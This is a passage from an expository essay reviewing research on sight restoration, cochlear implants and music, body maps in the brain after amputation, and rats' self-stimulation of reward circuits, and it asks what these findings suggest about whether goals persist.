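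Such cases are not a fair sample. Gregory and Wallace found S.B. through a newspaper, and Sacks heard about Virgil from the fiancée's father. Patients who adjusted without trouble were less likely to be written about. Even so, some of the recorded patients did well. Sacks quotes the ophthalmologist Alberto Valvo, who saw "a renaissance of personality" in patients once they could use their new sight. *Learning to see after early and extended blindness* (May, Arach and colleagues, 2022) describes two siblings who reacted very differently to gaining sight. Their doctor thought that curiosity about the visual world and time spent among sighted children had helped.

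### Children treated in India

Project Prakash, which researchers at MIT started in 2005, finds children in India with treatable blindness and pays for their surgery. MIT Technology Review's *The Gift of Sight and the Science of Seeing* (2012) reports that when the researchers asked patients how the world looked after the bandages came off, the answer was "Pretty much the same". The researchers had expected the moment to be dramatic.

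Later results were much better than those in the old case histories. Kalia, Gandhi and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the impact of a program for late surgical intervention*, surveyed 64 patients aged 5 to 22 who had gone blind before their first birthday. Nearly all said their lives had improved after surgery. They reported getting around more easily, being safer and more independent, and mixing more with other people.

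This is the best evidence that S.B.'s decline was not the usual result of gaining sight, at least for young people. A child has no decades of achievement as a blind person to look back on, and has not yet missed out on a career. But the patients rated the change in their own lives, and they were reporting to the project that had paid for their operations. Kalia and colleagues also found no significant link between quality of life and how well the patients could see. Even a little sight may help a great deal, or some of the answers may have reflected gratitude and the attention the patients received. Comparing these patients with similar children who received canes and job training instead of surgery would help settle this.

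*Scholastic status of congenitally blind children following sight surgery* reports that regular schools refused several of the children even after surgery, because they still saw poorly and weren't used to print. A child refused this way may want an education as much as before but still not get one.

Of the 42 studies that May and colleagues reviewed, only five focused mainly on quality of life. More than half were mainly about how the brain develops.

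### Retinal implants for people who lost their sight late

People who lose their sight late in life can find it hard to adjust when some of it returns, even though they already know what print and faces look like and so should have less to learn. One man's sight failed gradually in middle age, and a corneal graft at 56 let him read again with a magnifier. But he never went back to work or to driving, and a year later he still lacked confidence with other people. He said he didn't feel able to come out of retirement, so he may still have wanted to work and drive but lost the confidence to do so.

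*Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of an implant in 38 people with an average age of 79. All had lost their central vision to macular degeneration, a disease of the retina, but still had some peripheral vision. A surgeon places the implant, a chip two millimetres square with 378 light-sensitive pixels, under the retina. A camera on a pair of glasses films the scene, and the glasses project the image onto the chip in near-infrared light. The chip turns the light into electrical pulses that stimulate the surviving nerve cells.

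The main measure of benefit was reading letters on an eye chart. Researchers score this in logMAR, the base-10 logarithm of the smallest detail a person can make out, measured in minutes of arc. The trial counted an improvement of 0.2, or ten letters, as meaningful. That corresponds to seeing detail

10^0.2 ≈ 1.6 times finer.

After a year, 26 of the 32 people still available for testing had improved by at least that much. With the glasses, they gained an average of 24.5 letters, which meant they could see detail about three times finer. Much of this gain depended on the zoom. Without it, the implant gave an average acuity of 20/417, about as sharp as the participants' remaining natural vision. The implant let them see enlarged letters in the centre of their view, where they had been blind, while keeping their natural vision around the edges.

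At home, 27 of the 32 used the device to read letters, numbers or words. In *PRIMA Implant Brings Vision Restoration Within Reach*, Frank Brodie, one of the trial's authors, told the BrightFocus Foundation that patients could read again, but not quickly. They had been able to read long before their sight failed, so their reading at home suggests they still wanted to, though some of it may have been practice.

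Twenty-two participants reported medium-to-high satisfaction. But a questionnaire about how poor vision affected their lives showed no change in behaviour. Holz and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to detect a difference on the questionnaire, which may also not be sensitive enough for people who see so little. There was no comparison group, so the satisfaction scores may partly reflect a year of training and attention. The maker, Science Corporation (2026), announced European approval in July 2026. In October it reported in *Science Corp. Announces Long-Term (36 Months) Results of PRIMA BCI Clinical Trial* that the improvement had lasted three years.

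Eye charts don't measure what patients want to look at. Before surgery, researchers could ask each patient what they most hope to do with their sight, such as read their own post or see a grandchild's face. A year later, they could ask whether the patient does it and whether it still matters to them.

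## Cochlear implants, speech and the enjoyment of music

*Longitudinal adaptations in neural and behavioral systems following hearing restoration* (Mo, Alain and Dimitrijevic, 2026) reports that more than a million people with severe or profound hearing loss have received a cochlear implant, which stimulates the auditory nerve directly. The PRIMA trial tested its retinal implant in 38 people. Most adults who went deaf late in life learn to understand speech through a cochlear implant within months, but many get little pleasure from music. Researchers have asked these users about enjoyment as well as testing their skills, so there is much more evidence about feeling here than in tactile vision, where there are only a few reports of missing feeling.

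### How an implant turns sound into pulses

Sound entering a healthy ear vibrates a membrane inside the cochlea, the snail-shaped part of the inner ear. Moore (2024), in *The perception of emotion in music by people with hearing loss*, explains that the auditory nerve carries information about frequency in two ways. The first is by place, because high notes shake one end of the membrane most and low notes the other. The second is by timing, because nerve fibres tend to fire in step with the sound wave.

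An implant bypasses the damaged cells that normally turn vibration into nerve signals. A processor behind the ear splits the sound from a microphone into frequency bands, and each band controls one of a row of electrodes inside the cochlea. The sound in one band is roughly

x(t) = A(t) × cos φ(t),

where A(t) is the envelope, the slow rise and fall of loudness, and cos φ(t) is the fine structure, the rapid vibration underneath. Most processors keep A(t) and discard φ(t). They use A(t) to set the strength of electrical pulses that the electrode delivers at a fixed rate. The electrodes roughly imitate the way the cochlea sorts high notes from low ones, but the current from each one spreads and blurs the picture.

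The envelope carries the rhythm of syllables and the beat of a song, but little fine pitch. Better processors would only partly solve this. *Limitations on Temporal Processing by Cochlear Implant Users* (Carlyon, Deeks and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that bypass the processor and send simple pulses straight to one electrode. Even at the rates they hear best, users typically notice a change in pulse rate only when it reaches 5–20%. People with normal hearing can notice a change of less than 1% in the frequency of a pure tone. A semitone, the step between neighbouring piano keys, is a change of about 6%. For most users, increasing the rate beyond about 300 pulses per second, close to the D above middle C, no longer raises the pitch.

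### Learning to understand speech

*Functional Outcomes and Quality of Life after Cochlear Implantation* reports that a group of 32 patients recognised, on average, 3.1% of one-syllable words before surgery, 8.3% after one month, 29.7% after three months, 48.5% after six and 54.8% after a year, when 29 of them took the test. Individual results varied widely. In *Longitudinal Speech Recognition Changes After Cochlear Implant*, Ma, Fried and colleagues combined 22 studies covering 1,954 adult users deafened late and found that speech recognition improved fastest in the first three months and then tended to level off.

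Lip-reading helps most while the sound is still hard to follow. Baungaard, Sandvej and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Cochlear Implant Outcomes in Danish Adults*, tested 46 late-deafened adults wearing their usual devices, which for most included a hearing aid in the other ear. In a quiet room before implantation, they identified 58.9% of speech sounds by ear alone and 74.2% when they could also see the speaker. Two years after implantation, the scores were 92.1% and 94.9%, so lip-reading added little. With background noise as loud as the speech, their scores by ear alone rose from 23.4% to 61.7%.

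The implant sends much the same kind of signal after a year as after a month, so most of the gain probably comes from learning. Mo and colleagues followed 19 adults for a year from the day their implants were switched on. The volunteers listened to an audiobook, sometimes with other stories playing on either side, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. Over the first six months, this activity followed the rise and fall of the narrator's speech increasingly closely, and the change was smaller for the stories they ignored. As a person's brain activity tracked the narrator better, their hearing-related quality of life and scores on sentence tests tended to improve too. But the study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the tests.

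Already knowing a language by ear seems to help people understand speech through an implant. *Early Deafened, Late Implanted Cochlear Implant Users Appreciate Music More* (Fuller, Başkent and Free, 2019) compared 15 people who went deaf as adults with 16 who went deaf before the age of six but got an implant only after the age of 16. The people deafened as adults identified 82% of speech sounds, compared with 69% for those deafened early. The two groups identified simple melodies about equally well, although they were too small to rule out a modest difference. This suggests that the people deafened as adults were better at speech because they already knew what words sound like, rather than because they received a clearer signal.

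Conversation also provides corrections, since users can tell from a puzzled look or an odd reply that they have misheard. Corrections helped blind people learn shapes through the vibrating dental chair and probably help implant users too, but none of these studies measured how much.

### Emotion in voices

Implant users have more trouble with tone of voice than with words. *Individual variation in suprasegmental perception* describes an experiment in which people chose which of five emotions a speaker was expressing. Hearing listeners were right 89.9% of the time and implant users 44.9%, where guessing would give 20%. When the words and the tone conflicted, users relied more on the words, so they may believe someone who says "I'm fine" in a miserable voice.

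The missing pitch may not be the only reason implant users have trouble recognising emotion in speech. In *Normal-Hearing Listeners' and Cochlear Implant Users' Perception of Pitch Cues*, 20 hearing people recognised emotions in a made-up word better than 20 implant users did, even when the hearing people listened to a simulation of an implant. Years of deafness may make the task harder, or the simulation may be clearer than a real implant. Von Eiff, Frühholz and colleagues (2022) found in *Crossmodal benefits to vocal emotion perception in cochlear implant users*, a study of 26 users, that seeing a matching facial expression helps.

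Implant users' difficulty in recognising emotion in voices seems to matter in daily life. *Acoustics of Emotional Prosody Produced by Prelingually Deaf Children With Cochlear Implants* cites studies in which users' skill at this predicted their quality of life, while their general speech recognition did not.

### Music before and after deafness

In *Interactive Evaluation of a Music Preprocessing Scheme for Cochlear Implants*, implant users rated how often they listened to music on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 8.6 before they lost their hearing, 5.0 between losing it and getting an implant, and 5.4 with the implant. Bruns, Mürbe and Hahne (2016), in *Understanding music with cochlear implants*, found a similar pattern in 38 late-deafened adults, who rated how often they enjoyed music when they heard it, from 1 (very seldom) to 5 (very often). They remembered that, before losing their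 hearing, they had enjoyed music about as often as hearing people do. Their enjoyment fell when they lost their hearing, and the implant restored little of it, though they may have remembered their earlier enjoyment as greater than it was.

Bruns and colleagues also tested 15 adults who had been deaf since early childhood and received implants as adults. These people enjoyed music about as often as hearing people, and more often than they had before the implant. Yet they heard it no better than the people deafened late:

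| Test | Deafened late (38 people) | Deaf since early childhood (15) | Hearing (52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling rhythms apart | 83% | 85% | 88% |
| Telling melodies apart | 72% | 70% | 83% |
| Telling chords apart | 72% | 65% | 85% |
| Naming the instrument | 58% | 46% | 94% |
| Typical smallest pitch step noticed, middle register | 16 semitones | 20.5 semitones | 0.5 semitones |

Many cochlear implant users couldn't reliably tell which of two notes was higher, even when the notes were an octave (12 semitones) apart.

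Children who receive implants early also tend to like music. *Music perception and speech intelligibility in noise performance* reports that they enjoy singing, dancing and playing instruments, while most adults deafened late complain that they no longer enjoy listening to music. But the children don't hear everything in the music. Moore describes a study of 14 children, deaf from early in life, whose implants had been switched on at an average age of about three. They judged whether piano pieces were happy or sad with 77.5% accuracy, compared with 97% for 18 hearing children. Other experiments show that implanted children, like adults deafened late, judge emotion in music mainly by tempo and make little use of the difference between major and minor keys.

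Listening training may help adults appreciate music. *Development of the Musi-CI Training, A Musical Listening Training* describes a course of eight sessions over three months, which researchers developed with 37 implant users. 86% of them finished it, and a large majority said they appreciated music more afterwards. But they were judging their own progress on a course they had helped to design. For children, *Psychosocial and auditory factors that influence successful music-based auditory training* (Gfeller and Mallalieu, 2023) notes that earlier reviews found modest and variable benefits, and that many children dropped out.

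### Three explanations for the lost pleasure

The signal may lack what musical pleasure depends on. Vickers and Moore (2024), in *Cochlear Implants and Music*, say that adults deafened late are unhappy with music mainly because implants convey melody poorly and users struggle to pick out one instrument or voice from a mixture. Changes to the signal do affect enjoyment. *Perfecting Sensory Restoration and the Unmet Need for Personalized Medicine* reports that users enjoy music more when it has fewer instruments. *Music Therapy Outcomes in Older Adults* cites a study in which users who kept wearing a hearing aid in the other ear enjoyed music more than those who had stopped, though those who kept it may have had more hearing left. But a poor signal can't be the whole explanation, because the adults deaf since early childhood enjoyed music with a signal at least as poor.

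Perhaps the signal is good enough, but users have to relearn the link between the new sounds and pleasure. Bruns and colleagues tested a related link, between music and meaning. They played short classical excerpts, each followed by a word that fitted the music, such as "devotion" after a church hymn, or one that didn't. In hearing people, a word that doesn't fit produces a stronger electrical response in the brain about 0.4 seconds later. The adults deafened late showed this effect too, so they could still connect music with its old meanings. The adults deaf since early childhood did not show it, although they enjoyed music more. Understanding what music suggests is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for enjoying it. The link to pleasure could still need relearning. The training results fit that idea, but they would also fit if people had learned to choose simpler music or to expect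 less of it.

The remaining explanation is that people deafened late are disappointed because they remember how music used to sound. This accounts well for the difference between the two groups of adults. In Fuller and colleagues' study, none of the 11 people deafened late who answered the questionnaire said that music sounded pleasant, while three of the 13 deafened early did. People deafened early who identified melodies better also tended to rate the quality of music higher. This held in all six versions of the melody test, although with 11 people the relation was statistically reliable in only one. There was no clear relation among those deafened late. This pattern would be expected if people deafened early judged music by what they could hear, and the others by what they remembered.

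Some findings don't fit the idea that memories of better sound are the main problem. *Perfecting Sensory Restoration* describes 23 implanted children who enjoyed music more, not less, if they had heard better, and for longer, before the implant. The groups of adults also differed in other ways. In Bruns and colleagues' study, the people deafened late were 65 on average and the others 36. Classical music was the older group's second favourite style but wasn't among the younger group's top three, and an orchestra is hard to follow through an implant. Fuller and colleagues found no difference in how much their two groups listened to music after implantation. People who have never heard music normally may also give it a higher score without getting more pleasure from it.

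The findings suggest that the implant's poor signal limits enjoyment of music and that memories of normal hearing make the loss worse. Researchers have found less evidence for relearning, but they have also tested it less. To separate the effects of memory and signal, they could ask people deafened late to rate old favourites and unfamiliar pieces of similar complexity. The favourites should disappoint more if memory is the problem, while both should disappoint equally if the signal is.

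### Wanting to talk and wanting to listen

Someone who asks when the train leaves has a world goal: she succeeds if she learns the right time, whether she hears it through an implant, reads the speaker's lips or sees it on a board. When she wants to hear a string quartet, part of what she wants is the experience of hearing it. An app could show her exactly which notes the musicians were playing without giving her that experience. She may also want real musicians in front of her and a friend in the next seat, so her goal is only partly a sensor goal. A coarse channel can therefore give people most of what they want from a conversation but only part of what they want from music.

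After getting a cochlear implant, people may want music as much as ever. *The Music-Related Quality of Life (MuRQoL) Questionnaire* reports that users who once heard music normally often have a strong desire to enjoy it again. *Music Appreciation of Cochlear Implant Users versus Normal Hearing Individuals* cites a study in which most users went back to music after implantation, although they spent less time listening to it, and another that found less desire for music. Users who listen less may have stopped caring about music, or they may have given up on a poor imitation of it. To find out which, researchers could ask how much trouble users would take to hear an hour of music as it used to sound, since those who had stopped caring wouldn't take much.

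People can also enjoy conversation partly for its sound. A man with an implant can tell that his wife is amused if he can see her face. But if he also loved the sound of her laugh, he has lost some of what he enjoyed about talking to her.

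## Amputation, artificial limbs and the brain's map of the body

Adults who receive a cochlear implant learn to understand speech from a kind of signal that is new to their brains. The brain might do this by rewiring itself, so that areas that have lost their usual input take on new work. Or its model of the world might stay mostly the same, so that the person only has to relearn how incoming signals relate to it. The difference matters for goals because a goal about people or objects depends on how the brain represents them. Neuroscientists have argued about rewiring for about forty years, often over what happens to the brain's map of a hand after amputation.

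The brain's map of the body is in the primary somatosensory cortex, a strip of tissue on each side of the brain that receives touch signals from the opposite side of the body. Neighbouring parts of the body mostly have neighbouring patches on the strip, so the five fingers lie in order, though the face is next to the hand. This map is the small part of a person's world model that covers their own body.

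### Why researchers thought the face took over the hand

For *Somatosensory Cortical Map Changes Following Digit Amputation in Adult Monkeys* (1984), Merzenich, Nelson and colleagues removed one or two fingers from adult owl monkeys and recorded from the brain's hand area two to eight months later. The patch that had responded to a missing finger now responded to the fingers beside it. Because the change covered such a short distance, researchers took about two millimetres to be the limit. In 1991, Pons and colleagues examined monkeys that had lost all feeling in an arm and found that touching the face activated the arm's whole former area, 10 to 14 millimetres across. They named this "massive cortical reorganization", according to *Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training*, which one of Pons's collaborators co-wrote.

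Findings in people seemed to agree. *From Amputation to Persistent Pain* describes a 1995 study in which Flor and colleagues linked changes in the brain's map of the body to pain in the missing limb. Some amputees also said that a touch on the lower face felt like a touch on the missing hand, as if the hand's part of the brain now responded to the face. But Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, point out that early experimenters asked amputees only what they felt in the missing hand, which invites a positive answer. Later experimenters also touched other parts of the body, asked about the intact hand, and tested people with two hands. In these tests, amputees reported such feelings no more often in the missing hand than in the intact one, and no more often than people with two hands did.

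### Three people scanned before and after losing an arm

Most studies of human amputees had compared them with other people, so they couldn't show whether anyone's map had changed. Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, scanned the same people before and after surgery. Over seven years they recruited 18 people who were expecting to lose a hand, but illness, surgical complications and withdrawals left only three who completed the tests. Each was scanned twice before the amputation and again three and six months after it. One was also scanned after a year and a half, and another after five years. Sixteen people with both arms had four scans on a similar timetable.

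In the scanner, the participants followed instructions on a display to tap a particular finger, purse their lips or curl their toes. After surgery, they tried to make the same finger movements with the missing hand. All three had a vivid phantom hand and felt that they could move its fingers. When they tried, muscles in the stump contracted, and the movement areas of the brain became more active than when they only imagined moving. So they were actually sending commands to move the missing hand.

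The researchers compared the pattern of brain activity for each finger before surgery with the pattern for the same phantom finger six months later. The correlations were between 0.68 and 0.91, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means the patterns are unrelated. These correlations were normal for people who hadn't lost an arm.

The researchers also trained a computer program on the scans from before surgery to identify which of two fingers a person was moving, then tested it on phantom movements. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program was right about 90% of the time for the person scanned after a year and a half, about 89% for the person last scanned at six months, and 67% for the person scanned after five years. That last person already had trouble moving the fingers before the amputation, and the program had also done relatively badly on their scans from that time.

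To see whether the face had moved in, Schone and colleagues divided the strip into 49 segments and worked out where the activity for the lips was centred:

centre = Σ (i × aᵢ) ÷ Σ aᵢ,

where aᵢ is the activity in segment i. If the lips had been taking over, their centre would have moved towards the hand. After six months it had moved no more than it did in people with both arms, and activity for the lips inside the hand area was also normal at the last scan. The maps of 26 other people, who had lost a hand or arm 23.5 years earlier on average, looked much the same, which makes a slow takeover unlikely too.

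In two of the three people, the fingers were slightly less distinct from one another at the last scan than before surgery. Schone and colleagues think the long gaps between scans could account for this, but they could not check this because they had no scans of the comparison group over such long periods.

### How a map can seem to change

Researchers have usually drawn these maps by a "winner-takes-all" rule, which labels each patch of cortex with whichever tested body part activates it most. If a patch responds with a strength of 10 to the middle finger and 4 to the index finger, the map labels it "middle finger". If the middle finger is then amputated, researchers can no longer test it, so the map labels the patch "index finger", even though the patch's response to the index finger is still 4.

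Makin and Krakauer describe an experimental example of this. The experimenters numbed people's index fingers with an injection and mapped the other four fingers, whose brain areas seemed to spread into the index finger's. When they left the index finger out of their analysis of scans from before the injection, they got a statistically identical map.

This doesn't explain everything found in monkeys, whose hand area does begin to respond to the face when an arm loses all feeling. That response disappears if researchers silence the hand's relay station in the brainstem, but not if they silence the face's area of cortex. Makin and Krakauer conclude that signals from the face join the hand's old pathway before it reaches the cortex, which receives them along its usual route. A related experiment also counts against new wiring. After researchers cut a nerve in a monkey's hand, most of the change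 appeared the same day, too soon for new fibres to have grown.

Some researchers remain unconvinced, including Ben Godde, a neuroscientist who took no part in the amputation study. He told Askham (2025), in *Adult human cortex does not reorganize after amputation*, that maps measured by touching the body might shift even if maps measured during movement don't. He also suspected that the three people's damaged arms had altered their maps before the first scan. Makin, who led the study, replied that moving the lips also stimulates their touch receptors, so the scans should have shown any spread of the lips' area. Her reply doesn't address the missing hand, which has no skin to touch. Evidence about the hand comes from a transplant study that Makin and Krakauer cite, in which touching a transplanted hand activated the old hand area about as much as in people with their own hands.

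Some evidence conflicts with this. *Ipsilateral inhibitory rTMS restores interhemispheric motor cortex balance* reports that two amputees with phantom pain had enlarged maps of the remaining part of the limb in the motor cortex, which controls movement. *Somatotopic Organization of the Ventroposterior Nucleus of the Thalamus in Macaque Monkeys*, published in 2026, still describes the monkey findings as reorganisation and says that its form depends on the injury and the animal's age. Most of the human evidence for stable hand maps comes from Makin and her collaborators, and their before-and-after comparison included only three people, too few to rule out exceptions. But it is the most direct test so far, and it found no takeover.

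### Changes early in life

The hand map depends much more on experience while it is forming than afterwards. Wesselink, van den Heiligenberg and colleagues (2019), in *Obtaining and maintaining cortical hand representation*, compared 18 amputees with 13 people born without a hand. They measured how closely the pattern of similarities among the fingers in each person's map matched the usual human pattern. The average correlation was 0.75 in amputees, who had lost their hands an average of 18 years earlier, and 0.29 in those born without one. Three amputees who barely felt a phantom hand any more still averaged 0.83. People apparently need a hand to develop a normal map of it, but can keep that map after losing the hand. Root, Muret and colleagues (2022), in *Complex pattern of facial remapping in somatosensory cortex*, likewise found changes in the face's map in people born without a hand,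 but not in people who had lost one.

Experiments on ferrets show that changing a brain area's input early in life can change what that area does. On the day after birth, researchers redirected nerve fibres from the ferrets' eyes to the relay station that normally supplies the auditory cortex. When the animals grew up, patches of their auditory cortex responded to lines at particular angles, as the visual cortex normally does. In a follow-up study, researchers trained such ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds, and found that the animals used their rewired auditory cortex to see. The ferrets could still detect lights after the researchers destroyed the normal visual pathway, but mostly lost this ability after the rewired cortex was destroyed too.

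Something similar seems to happen in people born blind. Their visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille, and in one experiment they made twice as many reading errors when magnetic pulses were aimed at the back of the head as when the pulses were aimed at the air.

Makin and Krakauer argue that neither case shows an area acquiring a new function, which they say would require it to receive a new input, perform a computation it doesn't normally perform, and use the result to guide behaviour. The ferrets only had to notice a light, not tell one angle from another, and visual and auditory cortex may process whatever signals they receive in similar basic ways. In the Braille case, pulses over the visual area disrupted reading more than pulses over the touch area for the reading hand, which is odd if the visual area was merely helping with touch. Pulses over the visual area also disrupt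 blind people's understanding of words, and the effects of the pulses spread to other parts of the brain. Sighted people who learn Braille by touch also start using a "visual" area that handles written words, so everyone may have this capacity.

Children who gain sight late are further evidence for Makin and Krakauer's view. The two researchers note that children as old as 12 can see some things immediately after cataract surgery and are fooled by ordinary visual illusions. This would be surprising if the children's visual cortex had been fully taken over by other functions.

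The best reply concerns language and arithmetic. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, accept Makin and Krakauer's criteria as a reasonable strict definition. But they point out that in people born blind, the visual cortex responds more strongly to grammatically complex sentences and is sensitive to the difficulty of sums. People with stronger responses also tend to do better on grammar tests. It's hard to see how amplifying a weak existing input from touch or hearing would produce this. But a brain area can be active during a task without being needed for it, and Xiao and colleagues don't claim that anyone has conclusively shown an entirely new computation.

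Scans of babies partly support both sides. *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* compared 475 infants with 30 blind and 50 sighted adults. In the infants, activity in the secondary visual areas was more closely coupled with the front of the brain, which handles higher thinking, than with areas for touch and hearing. Blind adults have the same pattern, while sighted adults have the reverse. The links that blind adults use therefore seem to be there from the start, as Makin and Krakauer would expect. But seeing then changes these links, so experience also helps determine which other areas the visual cortex works with.

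People can also learn to use a substitute sense without recruiting the visual cortex. In *Recruitment of Occipital Cortex during Sensory Substitution Training* (2011), Ortiz, Poch and colleagues trained 18 blind people to identify the angle of lines felt on the palm, for an hour a day, five days a week, over three months. At first they missed 15% of the lines and misjudged another 7%, but by the end both figures were below 1%. Seven of them began to "see" the lines as flashes of light, and their visual cortex became active. The other eleven also learned the task, but without the flashes or the visual cortex activity. The scalp electrodes could locate brain activity only roughly, so they may have missed some visual cortex activity in the second group.

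The early cases, though dramatic, are less useful for studying whether goals last, because a newborn ferret or a baby born blind hasn't yet built up a visual picture of the world or goals that depend on one. These cases show how flexibly a brain can develop. A man who loses an arm at fifty is more relevant because he already has plans that involve his hands.

### Giving a new signal to an old map

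Engineers can use the brain's map of a hand even after the hand is lost or numb. Makin and Krakauer describe a paralysed person with electrodes in the hand area of the cortex. Small currents produced feelings of touch only in the numb hand, and different electrodes produced them in different parts of it. Stimulating the nerves left in an amputee's arm can also cause feelings in the missing hand. Surgeons can instead redirect these nerves into the chest, where they grow into the skin, and a touch on the chest can then feel like a touch on the hand.

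A designer can therefore stimulate one point after another and ask the user where each touch seems to be. If one point feels like the thumb, the designer connects it to a pressure sensor on the artificial hand's thumb. When that thumb presses against a cup, the user feels something in the missing thumb. Because the signal already feels like a touch on the thumb, the user has much less to learn than the blind people in the vibrating chair, who had to learn what the patterns on their backs meant, largely by moving the camera.

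*Somatosensory Misalignment* reports that redirected nerves have given amputees helpful feedback from artificial limbs. Feeling which finger is touching a cup could help someone hold it without watching, though location alone doesn't show how firmly to grip. Schone told the University of Pittsburgh School of Medicine, in *Gone but Not Forgotten*, that designers can now aim for finer detail, such as the tip of a particular finger, because the brain's maps of the body are stable.

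The old map can also cause problems. Surgeons sometimes treat a paralysed arm by joining nerves from between the ribs to a nerve in the upper arm. A touch on the arm may then feel like a touch on the chest. *Somatosensory Misalignment* cites a series of 176 such patients, most of whom had this experience. The feeling moved completely to the arm in only three of them, who were three, four and eight years old when they had the surgery. Adults can presumably learn that the feeling in their chest means something is touching their arm, but they may go on feeling it in the chest for years.

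Injured nerves can scramble the signals from a hand that is still there. After surgeons rejoin a cut nerve, its fibres grow back without a guide, and a fibre that used to serve the middle finger may end up in the ring finger. Weber, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting a nerve of the hand alters the organization of digit maps*, vibrated the fingertips of 21 people with repaired nerves and 30 uninjured people. The patients' fingers produced patterns in the brain that were as distinct as the uninjured group's, but the patterns were related to one another in unusual ways, especially for the middle finger. Weber and colleagues think the cortex may be largely stable and that the signals now reach it from the wrong places. This would fit the amputation results, since an amputation removes the signals without mixing them up. It wouldn't explain why the maps of the patients' uninjured hands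 were also somewhat unusual. Weber and colleagues suggest the patients may have changed how they used both hands.

Despite the altered maps, all 21 patients could tell which finger was vibrating. In a separate test of 19 of them, they were less precise than other people at pointing to where they had been touched, but only four mixed up their fingers unusually often. One patient often felt a touch on the index finger as a touch on the middle finger. Either most of the nerve fibres had grown back to the right finger, or the patients had learned to interpret signals from the ones that hadn't.

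### What this suggests about goals

These studies measured maps and skills, so any conclusion about goals is an inference. The evidence in adults fits better with the brain keeping a stable model and relearning how the senses connect to it than with wholesale rewiring. Adults seem to relearn what a signal indicates about the world more easily than where on the body they feel it. Implant users learn that a strange new sound is the word "bread", while adults with rerouted nerves may go on feeling a touch in the wrong place for years.

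A stable model would make it easier for goals to last. Suppose a woman wants to pick up her granddaughter. Her goal depends on what her brain represents about the child and about her own arms. If those parts of the model stay the same, the rest of her brain can keep using them. If they took on new functions, everything that relied on them would have to change too, or the goal would come to be about something else. Makin and Krakauer similarly argue that rewiring in general would help only if the rest of the brain could correctly interpret the rewired area's new output.

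But a person's goals may change independently of the brain's map of the hand. A pianist could keep a perfect map of a lost hand and stop caring about the piano, or still long to play after the map had faded. Schone and colleagues asked their three participants how difficult everyday activities were, but not whether they still wanted to do them. They also filmed the participants wrapping a present before and after the amputation, to see how they made up for the lost hand, but did not report the results.

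Monkeys provide slightly more direct evidence. *The reactivation of somatosensory cortex and behavioral recovery after sensory loss* (Qi, Kaas and Reed, 2014) describes monkeys after an operation that cut the main touch fibres from one hand and silenced that hand's area of the cortex. The monkeys still reached for food, though they preferred to use the other hand. When they used the affected hand, they fumbled more and began turning it over to see whether they had picked anything up. They still wanted the food, but because they could no longer feel it properly, they checked for it by sight.

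## Direct stimulation of the brain's reward circuits

The monkeys with a numb hand could no longer feel their food properly, but it presumably tasted as good as ever. An electrode in certain parts of the brain instead leaves the senses alone and gives an animal a reward signal without its having found food, water or a mate. Rats work hard for this stimulation, and some go without food to get it. The few people who have had it don't seem to have lost their other goals, but one woman could hardly act on hers.

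### Rats that pressed for a current

The psychologist James Olds discovered the effect by accident. He was aiming for a rat's midbrain, but he was new to the surgery and the electrode ended up much farther forward (Norgren, 2015, *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*). He let the rat wander on a table top and switched on the current whenever it was in a particular corner. The rat kept going back to that corner, and when Olds chose a different spot, the rat came to prefer that one instead.

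Olds and his colleague Peter Milner then let rats switch on the current themselves by pressing a large lever in a box (Olds and Milner, 1954, *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*). On two consecutive days, each press delivered a brief current for the first three hours and did nothing for the next 30 minutes (NeuWrite West, *Olds & Milner, 1954*). Rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, pressed regularly for as long as the current was available. Olds and Milner thought the current's control over the animals was "extreme, possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward previously used". Rats with electrodes at other sites avoided the current or ignored it, depending on the site.

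*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports that rats familiar with the test box pressed a pedal that delivered no current at most about five times an hour. When the pedal stimulated an area towards the back of the hypothalamus, a small region that helps control hunger and other basic drives, they often pressed it about 5,000 times an hour. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. This endurance depended on where the electrode was placed, and a rat with a septal electrode pressed about 1,000 times a day whether it had access to the pedal for one hour or the whole day.

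The rats were seeking the current, not just repeating a movement. Olds had some of them run a maze for it. Their first run took over 100 seconds on the first day. On the fourth day, it took 12 seconds, even though they had felt no current since the day before, so they had evidently learned where to get it. In another test, rats had to cross a floor that gave them increasingly painful shocks. Well-fed rats put up with far more pain to reach the current than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours put up with to reach food.

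### Stimulation or food

In the 1960s several groups reported that hungry rats would neglect food to stimulate their own brains. One explanation was that the stimulation switched off hunger. Rossi and Stutz (1978) tested this in *The self-deprivation phenomenon* with 16 rats that could get water only during a daily half-hour session. One lever gave a drop of water and the other gave stimulation. Over four days, eight rats almost completely neglected the water. In a later test with food pellets in place of water, the same eight neglected the food. The other eight kept eating and drinking.

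Rossi and Stutz had recorded when each rat stimulated itself. They later delivered the same pattern of current to its brain without the rat having to do anything, and only the food or water lever worked. The rats then worked for food and water about as much as usual. They were still hungry and thirsty, so they had earlier chosen the current over food because they preferred it, not because it satisfied their hunger. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* reports a consistent result from a 2015 experiment, in which rats stimulated for up to six weeks lost weight only temporarily. It presents this as a refutation of the starvation studies, but its rats had no lever and never had to choose between stimulation and food.

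Rats choose food much more often when researchers limit how fast the animals can stimulate themselves. McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017), in *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*, gave five hungry rats 100 free choices per session between sugar pellets and a half-second burst of current. At every current strength tested, the rats either preferred the pellets or showed no clear preference. McMurray and colleagues used the weakest current that kept a rat pressing briskly and made it wait five seconds after each choice, whereas Rossi and Stutz had set the current to produce the fastest pressing and let their rats press again immediately. Five rats are also too few to rule out a modest preference.

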